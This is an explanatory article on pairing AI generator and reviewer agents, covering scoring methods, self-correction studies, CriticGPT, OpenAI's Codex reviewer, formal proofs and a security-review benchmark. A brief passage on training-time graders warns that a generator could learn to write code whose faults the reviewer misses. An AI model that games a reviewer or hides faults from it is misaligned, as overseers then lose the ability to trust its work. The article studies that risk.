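# Generator and reviewer agent pairs: how well they catch errors in AI-written research code and text

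## What is a generator and reviewer pair, and how is it scored?

A generator and reviewer pair consists of two AI agents. The generator produces a piece of work, such as a program, data analysis, proof or passage of text, and the reviewer looks for faults in it before anyone accepts it. This follows human practice, in which programmers read each other's changes before they go live and referees read papers before a journal prints them. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) counted more than four million accepted changes to public code that an AI tool had reviewed.

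Both agents run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. By itself, such a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the harness, gives it instructions and tools (for opening files, searching and running commands) and runs it step by step, passing the result of each step back to it. The model's context is the text it receives at a given step. A new session starts with an empty context unless the harness fills it, so the pair's designer can control quite precisely what information the reviewer gets about how the work was produced.

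### One cycle

A tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site for people learning to program, describes an open-source system of this kind called Claude Forge. The user describes a feature, and the system asks some questions and writes a specification. A generator drafts the code. A reviewer then starts in a fresh session, where it sees the code but none of the generator's reasoning. It writes its objections into a shared feedback file and either approves the code or requests changes. If it requests changes, the generator revises the draft and the reviewer checks it again. If they don't agree after three rounds, the system refers the disagreement to a human. According to the tutorial, this process has up to three times the computing cost of a single agent, and takes 30 to 45 minutes for a feature that a single agent would write in ten.

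InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a similar structure for writing whole applications, with a planning agent in front of the generator and reviewer. Both Anthropic and the tutorial compare the design to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images or other data and a second tries to tell them from the real thing. The comparison is loose because both of those networks learn from the contest, while a generator and reviewer normally change the draft without learning anything.

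Reviewers differ in what they are allowed to do. Some can only comment and leave the decision to somebody else, while others can accept or reject the work. Some can rewrite the work themselves, but they could then break things that were fine before. In Claude Forge, the reviewer can edit only the feedback file, and the generator cannot approve its own code.

Copilot, the coding assistant of the code-hosting site GitHub, has recently moved from commenting on changes towards accepting them. By default, it leaves comments that do not count toward the approvals a project requires, according to GitHub's documentation. In late August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Days later, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval of a pull request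 (a proposed change to a shared codebase) count toward the required total. The setting is off by default.

### Design choices

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared ten versions of the reviewer, which cover most of the choices that matter here. Claude Opus 4.6 had generated 30 pieces of work: Python code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks. In the simplest version, the same model reviewed each piece in the conversation where it had written it. In another, it was then asked to review the piece again. Two more versions were fresh-context reviews, in which the model worked in a new session without that conversation and saw the finished piece either with the user's original request or alone. The other six were cross-model reviews, in which a different model (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash) reviewed the piece with or without the request. Each version reviewed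 every piece three times, for a total of 900 sessions.

Even this careful grid does not isolate one choice at a time. Song points out that swapping Claude for GPT-5.4 changes the reviewing model, how capable it is, and the harness it runs in.

The designer also decides whether the reviewer can run code or only read the work. Read-only review, called static review, costs little and needs no test set-up, but the reviewer has to infer what a program would do without running it. A designer can also add more reviewers, more rounds, or a critic, which is a third agent that checks the review but not the work itself.

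### The scores

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 drafts and 300 of them contain a serious flaw. The reviewer flags 60% of the flawed drafts and, wrongly, 10% of the sound ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Sound drafts | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of flawed drafts that the reviewer flags, here 180 out of 300, or 60%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 180 out of 250, or 72%. The 70 flags on sound drafts are false alarms, and the 120 flawed drafts it approved are false approvals. Review lowers the share of flawed drafts from 30% overall to 16% among the 750 approved, so an approved draft may still be wrong.

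Precision depends heavily on how common flaws are. A reviewer that flags 60% of flawed drafts and 10% of sound ones has a precision of 86% when 500 of 1,000 drafts are flawed. When only 50 are flawed, it raises 30 true flags and 95 false ones, so its precision is 24%. Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of flawed and sound items, so precision measured on them will be higher than in a project where most work is fine.

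F1 is the harmonic mean of the two scores: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the example it comes to 65%. Zhang and colleagues explain in *CodeReviewBench* that the scores are combined because precision alone rewards a reviewer for keeping quiet and recall alone rewards it for flagging everything. But reviewers that behave very differently can have similar F1 scores. In tests by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely commented when it worked as an agent but was right fairly often, with a precision of 40% and a recall of 10%. When it saw only the change and its description, it found more of the problems but most of its comments were noise, with a precision of 9% and a recall of 43%. The F1 scores were 16% and 14%.

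When a reviewer gives a verdict on a whole piece of work, it is better to report how often it accepts faulty work separately from how often it rejects correct work. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of hardware designs written in code. Each pair had one correct and one faulty design, and the models saw one design at a time. GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the faulty designs but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. A reviewer that rejected every design would reach a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67% on this benchmark.

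These numbers don't measure the quality of the finished work, because the flagged drafts still need revision. Suppose the generator revises all 250 flagged drafts, repairs 140 of the 180 flawed ones and breaks 20 of the 70 sound ones. Those 20 are regressions, meaning work that was correct before the review and wrong after it. After revision, 180 of the 1,000 drafts are flawed, or 18%. With perfect repairs and no regressions, it would have been 12%.

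Scoring rules also differ in what counts as finding a fault. A reviewer can point at the right line for the wrong reason. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, give credit only if the reviewer explains the root cause of a security hole. In 68% of the misses they counted, the reviewer had reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. A looser rule would have counted many of these as successes. Song's rule is looser and requires only a matching line number. The choice of rule can make a large difference, at least for a weak model. In Mahmud's study, Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty designs faulty, but gave the real defect as its reason for only 41%.

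A reviewer can also miss an error by praising the passage that contains it. In one case from *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a human reviewer had objected that a file of instructions for coding agents referred to a directory that did not exist. The AI reviewer listed the same passage among the file's strengths. This lowers recall by the same amount as saying nothing would, but it leaves a reader who trusts the review worse off.

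Since findings are free text, researchers usually have another language model decide whether a finding matches a known fault, which adds some noise. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared one such judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with three expert developers on 60 reviews. The judge agreed with the majority of the experts 72% of the time, and the experts did not agree closely with each other. Different judge models mostly agreed on which reviewer was better but gave different absolute scores, so a recall of 30% in one paper and 40% in another may not show that the second reviewer is better.

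### Where the answer key comes from

Computing any of these scores requires a list of the actual faults in the work. Nobody has a complete list for work of realistic size, so researchers use three substitutes.

The first method is to plant errors in a piece of work on purpose, so the researcher knows where each one is and how many there are. Song's experiment used five per piece, 150 in all. But a piece may already have had other errors. If the reviewer correctly finds one of those, Song's scoring counts it as a false alarm because it isn't on the list of planted errors, which makes the measured precision too low.

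Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. Mahmud could test this directly because 42 of the designs existed in two faulty versions, one with a real bug (mostly failures of AI code generators) and one with a small mechanical change. Across all twelve reviewer models, 28 of 504 real bugs were missed, compared with only 9 of 504 planted ones. A plausible explanation is that a swapped operator stands out, while a bug written by a language model sits in code that looks right throughout. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary documents, though with very small samples. A model found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 statements turned into their opposites. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), which tests whether reviewers notice missing work in code, scores planted and real omissions separately, which seems wise.

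A second kind of key consists of faults that somebody confirmed later. For *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 software projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected the 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. These are real faults that mattered to someone, but the list omits bugs that nobody has fixed yet. None of the ten models tested had a precision above 8.1% by this key, although a panel of AI judges, checked against a human grader, found about 85% of the reported bugs to be genuine. The researchers estimate that even a tool that reported exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would have a precision of only 26% to 47%. Precision by this key is therefore a very poor guide to how many reports are false alarms.

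Researchers have handled this problem in several ways. Pereira and colleagues attach one known defect to each change and check whether the reviewer found it, counting other sensible comments toward a separate usefulness score. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) deliberately omits precision. Recall also has a problem, because it depends on which faults the answer key includes. Pereira and colleagues had a model discard defects that a reader could not infer from the code alone, which is fair to the reviewer but leaves out hard cases that occur in practice.

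Hidden tests, which the reviewer never sees, serve much like this key. Code that fails them is faulty, but code that passes may still be wrong in cases they don't cover. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), the researchers followed up 20 flags on code that had passed. Two flags led to an input on which the code and the reference solution gave different outputs, nine led to an input on which the outputs matched, and nine produced no usable input. The researchers chose not to label any of the flags true or false.

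The third key is what human reviewers wrote about the same work. Such comments are easy to collect because public projects hold huge numbers of them, but reviewers overlook some problems and skip others they don't care about. The *AACR-Bench* researchers started with 391 issues that human reviewers had raised, and had 1,505 after six models proposed more and 80 engineers checked the proposals. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), 1,189 of ChatGPT's 1,290 comments matched nothing that a human had said. Scored against the human comments, ChatGPT's precision would be about 8%, but that figure would not show whether the other comments were good. The *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns human comments into tests that a computer can run, which makes the matching more objective but cannot add the issues that humans missed.

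In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang and colleagues use a variant of this key that counts a comment as right if the developer then acts on it, so a valid comment that the developer ignores counts as wrong. They also scored 11 tools against a list of issues drawn up by experts. The two keys ranked the tools similarly by precision (a correlation of 0.69) but not by F1 (−0.05). They add that an incomplete list makes recall look too high, because recall is then calculated from too few faults. This holds only if the reviewer finds unlisted faults less often than listed ones, which is likely when the unlisted faults are ones everybody overlooked.

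Any of these answer keys may be wrong in places. Mahmud found six designs labeled faulty that actually worked and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Before their removal, they accounted for half of the bugs the models had apparently missed.

Another difficulty is that many benchmarks plant errors in human-written work, while the reviewer in a pair reads AI-written work, which contains different faults. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, ran automatic checkers over more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. Code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder was simpler and more repetitive than human code and had more unused parts, leftover debugging code and high-risk security holes, but human code was harder to maintain. These models are now old and the exact mix of faults will have changed, but recall measured on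 one kind of code carries over only partly to the other. In *Tricky²* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model add bugs to human-written programs. They concede that naturally occurring AI faults would be more realistic, but say that collecting them at scale isn't feasible because too few records show which code an AI wrote.

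## Why might a reviewer catch what the generator missed?

The usual answer is that checking work is easier than producing it. Solving a Sudoku means trying many candidates, but anyone can check a filled-in grid in a minute. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) gives this example and several others. By the same argument, the generator has to search an enormous space of possible programs for one that gives the right output on every input. The reviewer needs to find only one input on which the program fails, and anyone can confirm the failure by running it.

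The idea that checking an answer can be easier than producing one is older than AI. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects it to psychology, which distinguishes recalling an answer from recognizing it, and to theoretical computer science. The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think it can't, but nobody has proved this.

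### Why approving is harder than refuting

A reviewer that approves a program is claiming that it works for every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. The reviewer therefore needs an argument that covers all the inputs at once. Finding one may be as hard as writing the program, since a careful generator would have needed much the same argument to get the program right.

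P versus NP offers little reason to think reviewing is easier than generating, because it concerns problems whose solutions are easy to check. Producing work is sometimes easier than checking it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but someone who sees only the product has no publicly known fast way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also hands over the two primes, the check becomes easy. This is a good reason to make a generator submit tests or a derivation along with its work.

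Wei also notes that following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, and that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Reviewer agents typically do both kinds of checking, so the Sudoku example may not predict how well they will do.

A reviewer can be useful even if it can't rule out every fault. If it reports a security hole and gives an input that exploits it, the generator can test the claim and fix the hole, even if the reviewer missed other faults. An objection that can be tested this way deserves more trust than an approval from the same reviewer.

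How easily a reviewer finds a mistake also depends on which model made it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge each other's solutions. The reviewers recognized correct solutions more reliably on easy problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. Mistakes were harder to detect when they came from stronger generators. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at reviewing too, although this advantage mostly disappeared on the easiest problems. The models tested are fairly weak by current standards, but if the pattern holds for newer ones, reviewers will have to improve as generators do just to catch the same share of mistakes.

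### Early experiments, 2023 to 2024

In the first experiments, one model played both roles. In Self-Refine, a 2023 method, a model wrote a draft, gave feedback on it, and then revised it, without extra training. Self-Refine reported scores 5 to 40 percentage points higher than for a single draft, using models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On code, the gain was up to 13 points.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct one at first. They noticed that some earlier studies had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model never had the chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one. They tested self-correction with and without the key on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).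 The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds, no answer key | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without the answer key, every model did worse after reviewing itself. Llama 2 fell from 62% to 36.5% on GSM8K. Some drops are too small to mean much, such as GPT-4-Turbo's from 91.5% to 90%, a difference of three answers on a sample of 200 questions. The changes in GPT-3.5's answers on GSM8K suggest that self-review failed because the model could not identify which answers needed correcting. It kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it switched, it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse.

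Huang and colleagues also retested a Self-Refine task in which the model must write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original instructions did not clearly ask for all of the concepts, while the feedback step pointed out the missing ones. With those instructions, GPT-3.5 covered 53% of the concepts in its first draft and 61% after revision. When the researchers asked for all the concepts at the start, the first draft covered 82%, and revision lowered this to 75%. At least on this task, the apparent benefit of review came from telling the model to include every concept.

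They made an exception for outside feedback, such as test results. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) studied that case in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model wrote a program, and the researchers ran it against a full set of tests. If the program failed, the model received the error message, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a repaired version. The tests had already shown that the program was wrong, so the model only had to work out why.

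One study compared repair with using the same number of attempts to write new drafts and keeping any that pass. Repair often had little or no advantage. When GPT-4 wrote ten drafts of a program and one repair for each, its pass rate was 5% higher, in relative terms, than with 20 independent drafts. When it wrote two drafts and ten repairs for each, its pass rate was 3% lower than with 22 drafts. A second attempt can thus succeed simply because it is another attempt, and a study of review that leaves out this comparison will overstate what the review contributed.

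GPT-4 fixed its code much more often when it had better explanations of the errors. Sixteen programmers wrote feedback on 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests, with two pieces of feedback for each program. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own feedback and 52.6% with the programmers' feedback. The researchers judged 32 of 80 pieces of GPT-4's feedback to be obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 from the programmers. Some of the programmers' feedback expressed uncertainty, but none of GPT-4's did.

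OpenAI tried to improve the feedback by training a GPT-4-family model, CriticGPT, specifically to write it (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Despite its name, CriticGPT reviews the work itself, not another agent's review. OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors also checked that an existing reviewer model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this. They then ranked several reviews of the same code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write reviews that would rank highly. Knowing where the bug was made the ranking easier. Raters agreed less about reviews of unaltered code, and models that OpenAI trained only on those reviews did far worse.

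CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. Human reviewers had already caught all of those bugs, so they were probably easier to catch than average. CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections more often than humans did. Contractors who edited its reviews were about as thorough as the model alone and invented fewer bugs.

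OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first human rater had marked as flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its review agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated such answers without a review, only 6% received a similarly low rating. But the code samples in the main experiments were short, and CriticGPT could not open other files in a project.

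Newer models are better at improving their own answers, but only on some problems. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and graded each answer against a checklist. Claude Sonnet 4 could improve its own answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but on the 1,000 problems it gained only 0.8 percentage points over five rounds without feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1.

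When the researchers told the models which checklist items they had failed, most of the large models scored above 90% by the fifth round. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%, a gain of almost 80 points. The test was generous because the feedback came from the same checklist used for grading. Even so, the scores fit the earlier results. The models could mostly fix a fault once somebody had identified it, but were bad at finding faults themselves.

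### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

By 2025, OpenAI was checking its own code every day with the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe this reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They drew on the CriticGPT research but considered its methods unsuitable for practical use. One difference is how much code the reviewer can access. Most earlier systems gave the model only the diff (the lines a change adds or removes), perhaps with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but a change can look fine by itself and still break a function in another file that depends on it.

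OpenAI had GPT-5 review recent changes to popular open-source projects, and human evaluators judged its comments. With only the diff (the changed lines), GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the whole repository (all of a project's files) and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Special training for review improved the results further. OpenAI describes repository access and code execution together, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

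The training aimed at precision more than recall, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as a formula:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, using invented numbers, a comment has a 60% chance of being right and would save 100 minutes of later work. Checking it takes 15 minutes, and if it is wrong, it sets the work back another 20. The comment saves 60 − 15 − 8 = 37 minutes on average, so the reviewer should post it. A comment about a typo may be 90% likely to be right, but if it would save only 5 minutes and takes 5 to check, the average result is 4.5 − 5 − 2 = −2.5 minutes. The reviewer should not post it, even though it is probably correct.

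Checking a reviewer's comment can take a long time. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the same system, Trębacz recalls several comments on her own code that looked wrong at first, and she found they were right only after an hour of digging. She adds that even experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. This difficulty also makes the human evaluation of the reviewer less certain.

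The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. Acting on a comment is only a rough sign that the comment was right, but these figures show that a reviewer can raise objections to its own model's code that the author considers worth acting on. The generator and reviewer use the same underlying model here, so a difference in basic ability can't explain this.

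Trębacz and colleagues suggest that showing a code change is wrong takes less computation than writing it. To test this, they collected problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier reviewer model had reported and humans had confirmed. They gave GPT-5.1-Codex different computing budgets and measured how many of these problems it found. Using a small fraction of the generator's computation, it still found a large share of the serious problems. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

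Recall was consistently lower on Codex-written code than on human-written code, and recall on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. This may be because model-written code contains subtler mistakes, as the findings of Zhou and colleagues suggest. It may also be because a model tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it is prone to make, or goes easier on what looks like its own work. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

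The test set also favors the reviewer. It contains only problems that an earlier OpenAI model had found, so it leaves out faults that the whole family of models overlooks. The researchers acknowledge that the reviewer also gets no credit for discovering anything new. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can find certain kinds of fault using few resources, but much weaker evidence of how many faults remain.

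### Reviewing for training and reviewing for people

A reviewer can also grade a generator's work during training. The generator writes many programs, the reviewer scores them, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. Unlike the reviewer developers see, OpenAI designs this one to catch as many possible mistakes as it can, even if that means more false alarms.

The difference arises because reviewer errors have different consequences in training than with a human reader. In training, a false alarm withholds reward from a sound program, which wastes some computation but nobody's time. If the reviewer keeps missing one kind of fault, the generator earns full reward for programs that contain it and may learn to produce more of them. With a human reader, each false alarm takes up attention and reduces trust, while a missed fault may still turn up in tests or another review.

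The two reviewers also have different information. A training task can come with extra details about what a correct solution must do, so the grader can enforce the instructions strictly. In a real project the specification is often incomplete, and a reviewer that is too sure of what the developer meant will object to intentional choices.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single reviewer for both purposes could fail at both. A generator that has learned to satisfy a picky grader may write overly cautious or stylized code, which is harder to review. It may also learn to write code whose faults the reviewer doesn't notice. OpenAI can't measure this directly, so it checks whether the reviewer still raises useful objections to Codex's code about as often as to human code, and reports that so far it does. But the reviewer won't comment on faults that the generator has learned to hide, so the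 two rates could stay similar while the problem grew.

### What tests and proofs can settle

In static review, the reviewer can only predict what a program will do, while running the program shows what it does on at least one input. Wei points out that if people prepare good tests in advance, a computer can then check any number of solutions in seconds. Some systems have a separate agent run the code. At OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, one agent reads the changed lines and another installs the software and tries the changed feature as a user would. Wang and Smith write in *The Verification Stack* that the second agent reports its evidence and anything it could not verify.

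Tests can leave some inputs unchecked, and they can also contain the wrong expected output. If a generator misunderstands a request and writes both the program and its tests from that misunderstanding, the tests will all pass. A reviewer might notice the error by comparing the tests with the original request, but not by looking only at the results. Olausson and colleagues relied on a complete set of tests in their repair experiments, but they caution that real software projects often lack one.

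A formal proof can cover every input. In Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, the programmer writes a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the output, and a verifier checks that the program always satisfies it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests whether language models can write both a program and its proof. The researchers give the model a specification, run the verifier on its attempt, and return any error messages for another try. If the verifier is sound, a program that passes meets its specification, so the researchers hold the person who writes the specification responsible for its quality.

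A specification can easily be too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If its postcondition requires only that the result is not negative, the verifier accepts a program that always returns 0, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

They also checked what a verifier's approval meant in practice. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked things like whether the program would finish, but not whether its output was right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the specification. The other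 programs weren't necessarily wrong, and a few had a postcondition written out in full, which the 1.9% doesn't include. Still, "99.1% verified" would badly mislead most readers about what had been checked.

Their own system requires every program to have a postcondition tied to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust programming problems, and 14.8% failed on another. Weak or mistaken specifications are the likely cause, although errors in the tests or in the translation to Rust could explain some failures.

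When code has been proved to meet its specification, the reviewer no longer has to trace it, but someone still has to compare the specification with what the user wanted. A check called Post2Exe automates part of this comparison by turning the postcondition into a small program and running it on outputs known to be right or wrong. In the example of finding the largest number, it would show that the postcondition wrongly accepts 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. It can expose a gap only if someone has supplied an example of it, so a program with a valid proof can still fail to meet a requirement that nobody thought to test.

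## How many faults do reviewers find in ordinary software?

Most software has no formal specification, and its tests cover only some inputs, so a lot depends on what a reviewer finds by reading the code. The best model found 78% of the known faults on one benchmark from October 2026, while the top-ranked reviewer on another from the same month found 26%.

### Security holes in real changes

The higher figure comes from SecPRBench, in which Yang and colleagues tested whether agents notice a security hole in the change that introduces it. Many earlier benchmarks created test cases by undoing a later repair. That makes the reviewer's job too easy, because the change then centers on the lines that the repair fixed. SecPRBench uses the original changes, including their unrelated edits.

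The 265 changes come from nine widely used projects in C, C++ or Rust, including the Firefox browser, the encryption library OpenSSL and V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. The researchers started from vulnerabilities the projects fixed between January 2025 and June 2026. An AI agent traced each one back through the project's history to the change that seemed to have introduced it. This tracing often goes wrong, so the researchers took an input that triggers the fault and ran it on three versions of the code: before the change, after the change, and with the fix added. The failure had to appear only in the second version. This test and similar automatic checks settled 217 cases. People judged the other 48, which included faults that depend on the exact timing of two processes.

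The reviewer sees the change, its description and the rest of the project's code, but it can't see the project's history or search the web. The median change touches four files and 173 lines. The reviewer can report any number of findings, or none. It earns credit for a finding only by explaining what triggers the fault, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition fails.

Claude Opus 5.5 judges the findings. It first writes three to six conditions that distinguish the fault from similar ones nearby, then compares the findings with those conditions and confirms that the fault is present in the reviewed code. Opus 5.5 was also one of the models tested, which could have biased the results. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same reports, only seven of Opus 5.5's 265 results changed, four in one direction and three in the other.

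The table shows recall for the eight models, overall and for the two most common kinds of fault, with the estimated average cost of a review.

| Model | All faults | Memory faults | Logic errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 82.4% | 67.4% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 85.6% | 62.8% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 85.6% | 61.6% | $0.44 |
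| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 68.8% | 44.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 69.6% | 43.0% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 68.8% | 44.2% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 40.0% | 18.6% | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four are small enough to be due to chance, although GLM 5.3 cost eleven times as much per review as Opus 5.5. In the same harness, GPT-6 sol found 58 faults that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 sol found. That gap is much too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 dates from July 2026, so recall figures can be out of date within months.

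Every model except MiniMax M3 found at least 90% of the easy faults in SecPRBench, meaning those that at least six of the other seven models found. Of the contested faults, which only one to three of the others found, the top four models found 48% to 57%, the next three found 10% to 19%, and MiniMax M3 found 5%. A model's overall recall therefore depends heavily on how many hard faults a benchmark contains. If SecPRBench had contained only the easy faults, seven of the eight models would have looked nearly equal.

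Average recall was 73.1% for memory faults, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and 51.5% for logic errors, in which it follows the wrong rule. A plausible reason for the gap is that the rules about memory are the same in every program, while a reviewer can recognize a logic error only if it knows what this particular code should do. About a third of the logic errors came from V8, where recall was lowest overall, but the gap remained for every model in the other projects. Languages such as Python manage memory automatically, so the logic-error figures are probably the better guide for most Python code.

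Recall also fell when understanding a fault required several files, from 69.6% for one file to 38.5% for five or more. Large changes tend to involve more files, but the pattern held among changes of similar size.

The models' training data might have included some of these vulnerabilities, since the security reports and repairs are public. For five models, the researchers could compare faults repaired before and after the training data ended. Four did several points worse on the later faults and one did slightly better, but all of these differences could be due to chance. Prior exposure may have helped a little, but it can't account for most of the recall.

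### Right file, wrong cause

When a model missed a fault, it had usually looked in the right file. In 68% of the misses, it named the wrong cause in that file. In 22% it opened the file and reported nothing, and in 9% it reported problems only in other files. The right file is easy to find because the change under review nearly always includes it. GLM 5.3 almost always reported something when it missed a fault, while GPT-5.6 sol reported nothing in 35% of its misses.

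A model can come close to a fault and still misdiagnose it, as happened with a fault in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. A nine-line change left a request holding a pointer to text stored in the connection's memory. When curl closes the connection, it frees that memory, but the request still points to it. This is called a use-after-free, and attackers can often exploit it. All eight models reported something about the file. Four described a memory leak, which is nearly the opposite mistake because the program never frees the memory. The three OpenAI models called the line a logic bug.

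GLM 5.3 wrote that the text belonged to the connection, but concluded that the code had a leak and a possible future hazard. Sonnet 4.6 would have given it credit, but Opus 5.5 gave it none. The researchers checked the case by hand and agreed that it deserved none.

This strictness seems justified. GLM 5.3's report would at least lead a developer to the right lines, but a developer who believed the problem was a leak would probably add code to free the memory, and the use-after-free would still be there. The risk may be greater in a generator and reviewer pair, where the generator might act on the diagnosis before any human has read it.

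Yang and colleagues also had the same models review the repaired versions of all 265 changes, and the results give another reason to be strict about what counts as a detection. If any finding in the right file counted, 75% of these reviews would have been scored as detections, although the fault was no longer there. The same rule would raise average recall on the original changes from 63% to about 88%.

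These reviews can't show how often the models raise false alarms, though. The judge never ruled that a repaired fault was still present, but the models may still have claimed it was, because the judge had to check the code before giving credit and would have rejected such a claim. Findings about other problems might be real, because the answer key lists only one fault per change. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.6 findings on the faulty changes and 2.2 on the repaired ones, so a developer would have had almost as much to read for a repaired change.

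Other work suggests that false alarms are a serious problem in security review. *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a benchmark built by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to test whether models can tell real vulnerabilities from safe code that looks risky. The models raised many false alarms. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions a study in which the security company Forescout used AI to search existing networking software. Forescout's researchers examined 312 possible vulnerabilities and confirmed 99. The automated search took about 10 hours and the checking about 80, or roughly 15 minutes per candidate.

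### Two harnesses for security review

A model's recall also depends on the harness. The table's results come from general-purpose coding harnesses, but Yang and colleagues also tried two that OpenAI and Anthropic built for security work.

GPT-5.6 sol's recall fell from 55.8% in the ordinary harness to 47.5% in OpenAI's Codex Security, at about five times the cost. The drop came mainly from cases where the model reported nothing at all, which accounted for 21 of the 31 faults it found in the ordinary harness but missed in Codex Security. This may be partly because Codex Security's rules confine the review to the change and the code that directly supports it.

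Anthropic's Defending Code harness had the opposite effect, raising Opus 5.5's recall from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 cases it completed. It found all ten faults that involved the timing of simultaneous operations, while no model in an ordinary harness found more than six. It also found six of the 23 faults that all eight models had missed.

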